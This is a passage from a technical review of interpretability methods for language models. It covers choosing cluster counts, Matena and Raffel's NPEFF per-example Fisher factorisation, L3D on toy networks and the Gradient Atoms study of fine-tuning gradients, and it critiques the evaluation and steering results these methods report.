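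Liu and colleagues write 91 simple tasks in advance and track when models learn them, so they don't need to interpret clusters or choose how many there should be. But this method can only find skills that someone has already thought of.

### A number or a resolution

Some networks have a known number of groups that a good method should recover. The parity network was trained on 500 subtasks, and the transformer learned two operations, addition and division. Even in these cases, the right number depends on the question. Adam and colleagues' map had a third cluster for divisions of zero, which is a reasonable group to separate.

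In language models, it is often unclear what would count as the correct number of groups. Gordon and colleagues found four clusters for the opening angle bracket of a web page's tags and at least four for closing quotation marks in ordinary text. In each case, the clusters could be several separate mechanisms or one mechanism that works slightly differently in different contexts. Both descriptions can be true if the groups are nested, with small differences inside larger ones. The number of clusters then depends on how finely the examples are divided.

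Even if skills were perfectly discrete, the number of groups found in the same model would depend on the sample size. In the earlier model with 1,000 skills, a method that can detect any group with at least 20 examples would find about 60 groups in a sample of 10,000. In a sample of 780,000, the size that Gordon and colleagues used, it would find all 1,000, because even the rarest skill would have about 75 examples.

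Methods that don't require $k$ as an input require some other choice that determines it. In Gordon and colleagues' search, a cluster must have at least 20 members and can't be much larger than the about 10,000 tokens that the random walk reaches. They report that the results are robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but that other settings could move the boundaries between clusters.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, use an explicit cutoff to set the number of units. They trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, and estimated from gradients how much each stretch of training helped with each output word. They then added units one at a time to account for these improvements, stopping when the next unit would account for less than 3% of the original squared error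 in its layer. This gave 13 units, and a finer version gave 22. They haven't yet tested whether the same units appear when the network is retrained.

For language models, then, the number of groups, $k$, is best treated as a resolution that the researcher chooses, though this doesn't make the groups arbitrary. Commas after phrases about time may form a cluster at $k = 200$, 400 and 800, while another group appears only at $k = 400$. As with the settings of the loss kernel, the group that persists across values of $k$ is the better candidate for a shared mechanism, so a useful map would list each group's examples and the range of $k$ over which it appears.

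## Examples that use several mechanisms

Clustering assigns each example to only one cluster, however many clusters one chooses. The scaling curves of Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several mechanisms. If so, clustering leaves out some of the mechanisms behind most tokens. Quanta Discovery from Gradients avoids this problem by keeping only tokens that the model predicts correctly and with confidence. Matena and Raffel object that this favours simple linguistic behaviour and excludes harder tasks, in which the model often assigns substantial probability to several answers.

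The filter leaves plenty of text, since losses near zero are by far the most common. But a map of confident predictions omits all tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. Michaud and colleagues also found that these tokens account for most of the average loss.

The objection depends on networks having separate mechanisms to combine. Michaud and colleagues concede that treating learning as a smooth process may be simpler than supposing that most tasks involve many discrete skills. If learning is smooth, dividing an example among several mechanisms would be as artificial as assigning it to one.

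### Clusters, eigenvectors and non-negative sums

Of the five examples used earlier to show how eigenvectors handle overlapping mechanisms, the first two use one mechanism, the last two use another, and the third uses both.

| Example | Gradient | Two clusters | Three clusters | Scores on the top two eigenvectors | Non-negative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (1, 0) | A | A | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
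| 3 | (1, 1) | A or B | C | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 4, 5 | (0, 1) | B | B | 1 and −1 | 0 and 1 |

With two clusters, k-means puts example 3 in A or B depending on where it starts. With three clusters, example 3 gets its own, which looks like a third mechanism. The eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so they give the sum and difference of the two mechanisms instead of the mechanisms themselves.

The last column shows each gradient as a non-negative amount of (1, 0) plus a non-negative amount of (0, 1). We want this description because it gives each example a separate score for each mechanism and allows both scores to be high. But non-negativity alone doesn't determine the directions. The directions (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1) also reproduce all five gradients with non-negative amounts, although every example would then appear to use both mechanisms. To choose between the two pairs, we also have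 to prefer descriptions in which most amounts are zero.

### The per-example Fisher matrix

Matena and Raffel's method, *non-negative per-example Fisher factorization* (NPEFF), replaces each example's gradient with a matrix. If the model gives token $c$ the probability $p_c$, the *per-example Fisher matrix* is

$$F = \sum_c p_c\; \nabla \log p_c\; (\nabla \log p_c)^\top.$$

Each term is the outer product of a gradient with itself, weighted by the probability of the token. The sum describes how sensitive the whole set of predicted probabilities is to the weights. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

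$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is zero if nothing has changed.

A single loss gradient can miss part of this. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", a model gives "mat" a probability of 50% and "sofa" and "bed" 25% each. One weight raises the score of "sofa" and lowers the score of "bed" by the same amount. To first order, changing this weight doesn't affect the probability of "mat", so the gradient of the loss on "mat" is zero for this weight. The weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. If the weight moves by 0.2, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.01, which agrees with the exact value to two decimal places.

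The Fisher matrix also doesn't depend on which token came next, so the two continuations of "My favourite country is", whose loss gradients were exactly opposite, have the same Fisher matrix. The natural similarity between two Fisher matrices is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. This equals a weighted sum of squared inner products between gradients, one for each pair of possible tokens. It can't be negative, and it is zero when every gradient from one example is perpendicular to every gradient from the other.

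For a model with a billion weights, the full matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody writes it out. Matena and Raffel store only the weighted gradients $\sqrt{p_c}\,\nabla\log p_c$, after randomly projecting each one to between 8,192 and 16,192 numbers. When any token in the vocabulary can be the answer, they replace the tens of thousands of gradients with 16 random mixtures of them, then compress these to four.

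Even so, at Matena and Raffel's measured speeds, one GPU would take about four days to compute the matrices for 100,000 questions with ten possible answers, compared with 11 hours for the gradients. To reduce the computation, Matena and Raffel also test G-NPEFF, which applies the same factorisation to the outer product of a single gradient, that of the predicted answer's log probability.

With only two possible answers, the two versions are identical. Let $z$ be the difference between the two scores and $p$ the probability of the first answer. The gradients of the two log probabilities are $(1-p)\nabla z$ and $-p\,\nabla z$, so

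$$F = p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,(\nabla z)^\top.$$

G-NPEFF's matrix is also a multiple of $\nabla z\,(\nabla z)^\top$, and both methods scale their matrices to the same size before the factorisation.

### The factorisation

NPEFF looks for directions $h_j$ in weight space and non-negative coefficients $a_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big\| F_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\, h_j h_j^\top \Big\|^2,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Each direction is a *component*, and $a_{ij}$ is the amount of component $j$ in example $i$. The algorithm has four steps:

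1. Start with random directions and random positive coefficients.
2. For 1,000 steps, improve only the directions, by gradient descent.
3. For another 3,000 steps, also update the coefficients:
$$a_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; a_{ij}\; \frac{h_j^\top F_i\, h_j}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(h_j\cdot h_k)^2}.$$
4. Rescale the components to the same size so that their coefficients are comparable.

The numerator in step 3 is the example's sensitivity to moves along $h_j$, and the denominator is the same quantity for the current approximation. The coefficient therefore rises when the approximation is too low and falls when it is too high. Both quantities are sums of squares, so a coefficient can never become negative. If it reaches zero, it stays there, because each update only multiplies it. Matena and Raffel added step 2 because poor starting directions would otherwise send all the coefficients to zero.

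A non-negative sum of matrices is more restrictive than a non-negative sum of gradients. Example 3 has the gradient (1, 1), whose outer product with itself is a two-by-two matrix of ones. The matrices for the two mechanisms each have a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No weighted sum of them can produce the off-diagonal ones, which account for half of the squared norm of example 3's matrix. G-NPEFF therefore can't describe example 3 exactly as a sum of its two mechanisms. It would fit the example better with a third component along (1, 1), much as clustering did.

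The full Fisher matrix has this problem to varying degrees. Its entry for two weights is the covariance, under the model's predicted probabilities, between the weights' effects on the tokens' scores. This covariance is close to zero, and the sum works well, when two mechanisms have unrelated effects on many plausible tokens, but it is large when both promote "Italy" after "The Colosseum is in the country of". NPEFF is therefore better suited to mechanisms that affect different possible answers than to mechanisms that promote the same one.

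### Components in a model with 360 million weights

Matena and Raffel tested the method mainly on SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million weights, using four tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Possible answers | Examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Is this text about a film positive or negative? | 2 | 60,000 | 512 |
| Yahoo Answers | What broad topic is this question about? | 10 | 100,000 | 2,048 |
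| CLINC150 | What does this user want an assistant to do? | 151 | 23,700 | 512 |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question | Any token | 133,838 | 2,048 |

The examples with the highest coefficients usually have an obvious theme. In one Yahoo Answers component, they are questions about losing weight quickly, and in one TriviaQA component, they are questions about the year someone died. For each task, human raters looked at 50 groups made up of a component's top five examples and 50 groups of five random examples. They saw a definite or possible theme in 78% of the Yahoo Answers components, compared with 3% of the random groups, and in 90% of the TriviaQA components, compared with 1% of the random groups.

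The low false-positive rates show that the raters weren't inventing themes. But random questions are an easy control, because any method that groups similarly worded questions would do better than random selection. The raters also saw no groups from the other methods, so the ratings don't show that NPEFF's components are easier to interpret than gradient clusters.

A theme can also be a poor guide to when a component is active. One SST2 component seemed to respond to praise for a named actor or director. Its average coefficient on its top 128 examples was 0.192. Rewriting the reviews to be negative reduced this to 0.014, and removing the names reduced it to 0.094, as the theme would suggest. But Matena and Raffel also wrote new reviews praising directors such as Tarantino for which the coefficient was exactly zero.

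A Yahoo Answers component for questions about favourite things was sensitive to wording. Its coefficient was 0.569 for "What is your favorite Coldplay Song?" but 0.321 when the question began with "what's". For "What is your favorite song?" it was zero, and another component was active instead. The top examples therefore suggest what a component does, but finding its limits requires testing new examples.

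### Labels and predictions

To compare methods automatically, Matena and Raffel looked at the top 16 examples of each component. They called a component *prediction-tuned* if the model gave the same answer to all 16. If the 16 examples had the same correct answer but the model's answers differed, they called the component label-tuned but not prediction-tuned, or *LnP-tuned*.

They consider LnP-tuned components the clearest sign of polygenic behaviour. A component that responds only to positive reviews is relevant to the task, so if the model still calls some of those reviews negative, another mechanism has presumably outweighed it.

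The baselines included k-means clustering of gradients, a sparse autoencoder trained on activations, and the singular vectors of the gradients. The gradients all have length 1, so their singular vectors over examples are exactly the eigenvectors of the cosine-similarity matrix. Each cell gives the percentage of components that were prediction-tuned, followed by the percentage that were LnP-tuned. TriviaQA has no fixed set of labels, so it has only the first percentage.

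| Dataset | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clusters | Sparse autoencoder | Singular vectors of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 69.1 / 15.0 | 69.5 / 14.6 | 100 / 0 | 10.2 / 1.0 | 19.9 / 1.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | 35.7 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 0.3 | 99.9 / 0 | 6.3 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 0 |
| CLINC150 | 22.9 / 20.5 | 87.1 / 1.8 | 96.9 / 0 | 3.5 / 6.3 | 9.4 / 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | 27.4 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

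NPEFF had the most LnP-tuned components on all three labeled tasks. The ranking was the same on SST2 and Yahoo Answers in a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model. In GPT-2 Medium, NPEFF and G-NPEFF tied on SST2, as expected for methods with identical inputs.

But this measure probably favours NPEFF. Suppose two reviews rely on the same weights in the same way, but the model narrowly classifies one as positive and the other as negative. The gradients of the predicted answers then point in opposite directions, so k-means can't put the reviews in one cluster. NPEFF can group them, because an outer product doesn't change when its gradient changes sign. So the clusters' score of 0 on SST2 partly reflects the sign of the gradient and is weak evidence of how many mechanisms each example uses. Clustering the gradients of the difference between the model's positive and negative scores would be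 a fairer baseline, because these gradients don't flip with the prediction.

The two reviews would also count towards an LnP-tuned component even though they involve only one mechanism. Similar wording can have the same effect, since examples such as "slightly disappointed" and "left slightly disappointed", both in the top examples of one component, will nearly always have the same label. The measure also leaves out components whose top examples all have the same correct answer but get the same wrong prediction. Matena and Raffel found that such mismatches were common on SST2.

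They used these mismatches to build a simple classifier. It labelled each component by the correct answers to its top examples, then added up the coefficients for each label. The classifier was 88.7% accurate with NPEFF, while the model was 63.8% accurate without examples in its prompt. With six examples in the prompt, the model was 91.6% accurate, and the classifier's labels matched 89.0% of its answers. Matena and Raffel conclude that the prompt mostly helps the model use abilities it already has. That is plausible, but the classifier had access to the correct answers to thousands of examples, so its accuracy shows only that the components contain information about the labels.

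The same classifier was 84.8% accurate with gradient clusters and 65.3% with singular vectors. Clusters therefore contained nearly as much information about the labels as NPEFF did, even though they had no LnP-tuned components.

### Components that split

NPEFF also requires choosing the number of components. On held-out SST2 examples, the unexplained share of the squared norm fell from 54% with 32 components to 36% with 2,048, without levelling off. As with the number of clusters, the number of components is best treated as a choice of how much detail to show.

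Increasing the number of components tends to split general components into more specific ones. Matena and Raffel matched each component in a larger factorisation with the most similar component in a smaller one, then checked whether prediction-tuned components kept the same prediction when they split. On average, 85.9% of the matches kept the same prediction on SST2 and 47.1% on CLINC150. The CLINC150 result is arguably more impressive, because that dataset has 151 possible predictions and SST2 has only two.

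The directions were fairly stable across random seeds. With 512 components, matched directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.85 on SST2 and 0.91 on CLINC150. The coefficients were less stable on SST2, at 0.61, so the examples a component describes can vary more than its direction in weight space.

### Moving the weights along a component

Moving the weights along each component's direction in weight space is a more direct test than the tuning measure. It tests whether the finished network uses that direction on particular examples, whereas retraining without induction examples tested whether a circuit needed those examples to form.

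Matena and Raffel first removed the chosen direction's overlap with the others, except those whose absolute cosine with it was 0.5 or more. They used compressed sensing to undo the random projection, then moved the weights a fixed distance along the recovered direction. They measured the average KL divergence on the component's top 16 examples and divided it by the average on random examples. A ratio of 1 would mean the move affected both groups equally. They tried moving both ways and kept the higher ratio. For most tasks they tested 128 randomly chosen components and 1,000 random examples.

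| Method | SST2 | Yahoo Answers | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clusters | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| Singular vectors of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The top examples of the NPEFF components had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than average, so they weren't unusually sensitive to begin with. The effect also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, where NPEFF's ratios were 37.0 on SST2 and 34.4 on Yahoo Answers.

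Some of this success follows from the method. NPEFF gives an example a higher coefficient when the example is sensitive to moves along the component's direction, and the KL formula predicts that such moves will change the example's predictions. The experiment also shows that the formula still works for moves large enough to matter, and that the reconstruction preserves the directions. It doesn't show which algorithm the network runs on those examples, as Matena and Raffel acknowledge. The test would be stronger if it used new examples with high coefficients instead of the ones NPEFF was fitted to.

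NPEFF's lead over gradient clusters on CLINC150 is not reliable because it is small compared with the variation between runs. Across five random seeds, NPEFF's ratio there ranged from 9.4 to 21.6. On SST2 it ranged from 13.2 to 16.5, well above the ratios for both gradient clusters and singular vectors.

G-NPEFF has slightly higher ratios than NPEFF on every task, although it has far fewer LnP-tuned components on Yahoo Answers and CLINC150. Matena and Raffel attribute this to G-NPEFF finding mechanisms that affect the most likely answer, since disrupting those has a larger effect on the prediction. This makes sense, but it also means a high share of LnP-tuned components doesn't imply a more selective effect on the network.

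The comparison between G-NPEFF and singular vectors is the most informative for gradient-similarity matrices because both methods start from the same gradients, scaled to the same length, and differ only in how they decompose them. G-NPEFF's ratios are 3 to 13 times as high as those of the singular vectors. The gradients therefore contain directions that affect some examples much more than others, but individual eigenvectors mostly fail to isolate them.

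This is probably because leading eigenvectors can favour a moderate effect on thousands of examples over a strong effect on a few, as the block formula showed. The mechanisms may still lie in the span of the leading eigenvectors, since a suitable combination might be as selective as an NPEFF component. The experiment also drew at random from hundreds of singular vectors, so it didn't specifically test the top few. Compressed sensing works best when a direction is zero for most weights, which may put eigenvectors that mix many mechanisms at a disadvantage.

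### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Nobody knows the true mechanisms for the four language tasks. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) tested a related method, L3D, on small networks trained on tasks designed to produce known mechanisms. L3D takes the gradient of the difference between the network's output on each example and its output on another example chosen at random. It then learns a set of weight-space directions that can reconstruct these gradients using only the largest 10% of the coefficients in each batch. The coefficients can be negative, so L3D relies on sparsity instead of non-negativity.

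In one test, a network with ten inputs and only five hidden units learned to produce ten different weighted sums of its inputs. With so few hidden units, the mechanisms for different inputs have to share weights. L3D still found ten directions, one for each input. The values that Chrisman and colleagues recovered from these directions closely matched the true coefficients of the sums ($r^2 = 0.92$). Perpendicular eigenvectors can't represent this kind of overlap, but the experiment didn't compare L3D with them.

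Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on a deeper network that had learned to square each of five inputs separately. When allowed only three directions, L3D found three of the five squaring mechanisms without blending any together, and left out the other two. With five directions it found all five, and moving the weights along any one of them mainly changed the corresponding output. L3D can therefore recover overlapping mechanisms, but the training inputs were sparse, so each example needed only a few mechanisms, as the method assumes.

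The evidence from a real language model is much weaker. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention layer of a model with 8 million weights, trained on TinyStories, into 100 directions, with a reconstruction error of 40%. Many directions had recognisable top examples, such as "Once upon" followed by "a", or "Lily and" followed by a name. Grouping examples by their last words would produce similar lists. Chrisman and colleagues describe these results as mainly qualitative.

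### Sparse components of fine-tuning gradients

*Gradient Atoms* applies sparse decomposition to a larger model, Gemma-3 4B IT, to study what the model learns from fine-tuning rather than how it predicts single tokens. Gemma-3 4B IT is a version of Google's 4-billion-weight language model trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuning data are 5,000 instructions with responses, covering arithmetic, grammar correction, code, trivia and other tasks. Fine-tuning changes only 2.2 million weights added to the attention layers, and the gradients include only those weights.

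After the correction for curvature described earlier, each gradient has 6,800 entries. The method scales it to length 1 and approximates it as

$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j.$$

The directions $d_j$ are the *atoms*, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ makes most of the coefficients zero. At a penalty strength of 0.01, a typical atom was active on about half of the documents. At 0.1, the value used for the main results, it was active on about 100 documents. At 1.0, every coefficient was zero.

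To identify the meaningful atoms, *Gradient Atoms* uses a *coherence* score, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of an atom's top 20 documents. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The top five were for short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. The top 50 included three atoms for grammar correction and five for code.

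According to the paper, this is evidence that gradients reflect how the model responds rather than the subject of the response. Kim and colleagues' results on answer formats also support this, but they suggest a less interesting explanation too. Yes-or-no answers and one-word facts have distinctive formats, and the format alone may make their gradients similar.

The paper describes most of the other 457 atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures. Some surely are, but an atom can also have low coherence because it appears in polygenic documents. If two documents' gradients each consist of ten perpendicular parts of equal size and share just one, their cosine is 0.1, even if the shared part reflects a real mechanism. Ranking atoms by coherence therefore brings back the preference for monogenic examples that sparse decomposition was supposed to remove.

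The steering results fit this concern. The experiment moved the fine-tuned weights along each of five atoms, at five strengths and in both directions. For each atom, it measured how often the target behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. The table shows the highest and lowest rates across the ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
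|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five and by far the largest effect. The increase in bulleted answers from 33% to 94% is too large to be chance and is good evidence that this atom's direction controls the format. But only about 60 of the 100 questions invited a list, so the model must also have used bullets for at least about 34 of the other 40. The move increased the model's general tendency to write lists.

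The other increases, of 1 and 5 percentage points, could easily be noise, because a rate based on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points and each increase is the best of ten settings. The paper suggests that numbered lists hit a ceiling, but the unsteered rate was only 58%, and bulleted lists rose far above that.

*Gradient Atoms* states in its discussion that all five behaviours fell to near zero, but code fell only to 28%. Suppression is also weaker evidence than amplification, because any move large enough to damage the model can remove a specific format. At high strengths, the yes-or-no atom made the model's answers incoherent, and the atom for missing input made it reply "Okay." where it would normally ask for clarification. Moving the weights the same distance in random directions would show how much of the suppression is general damage. Measuring all five behaviours after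 every move would show whether, for example, the atom for bulleted lists also affects numbered lists.
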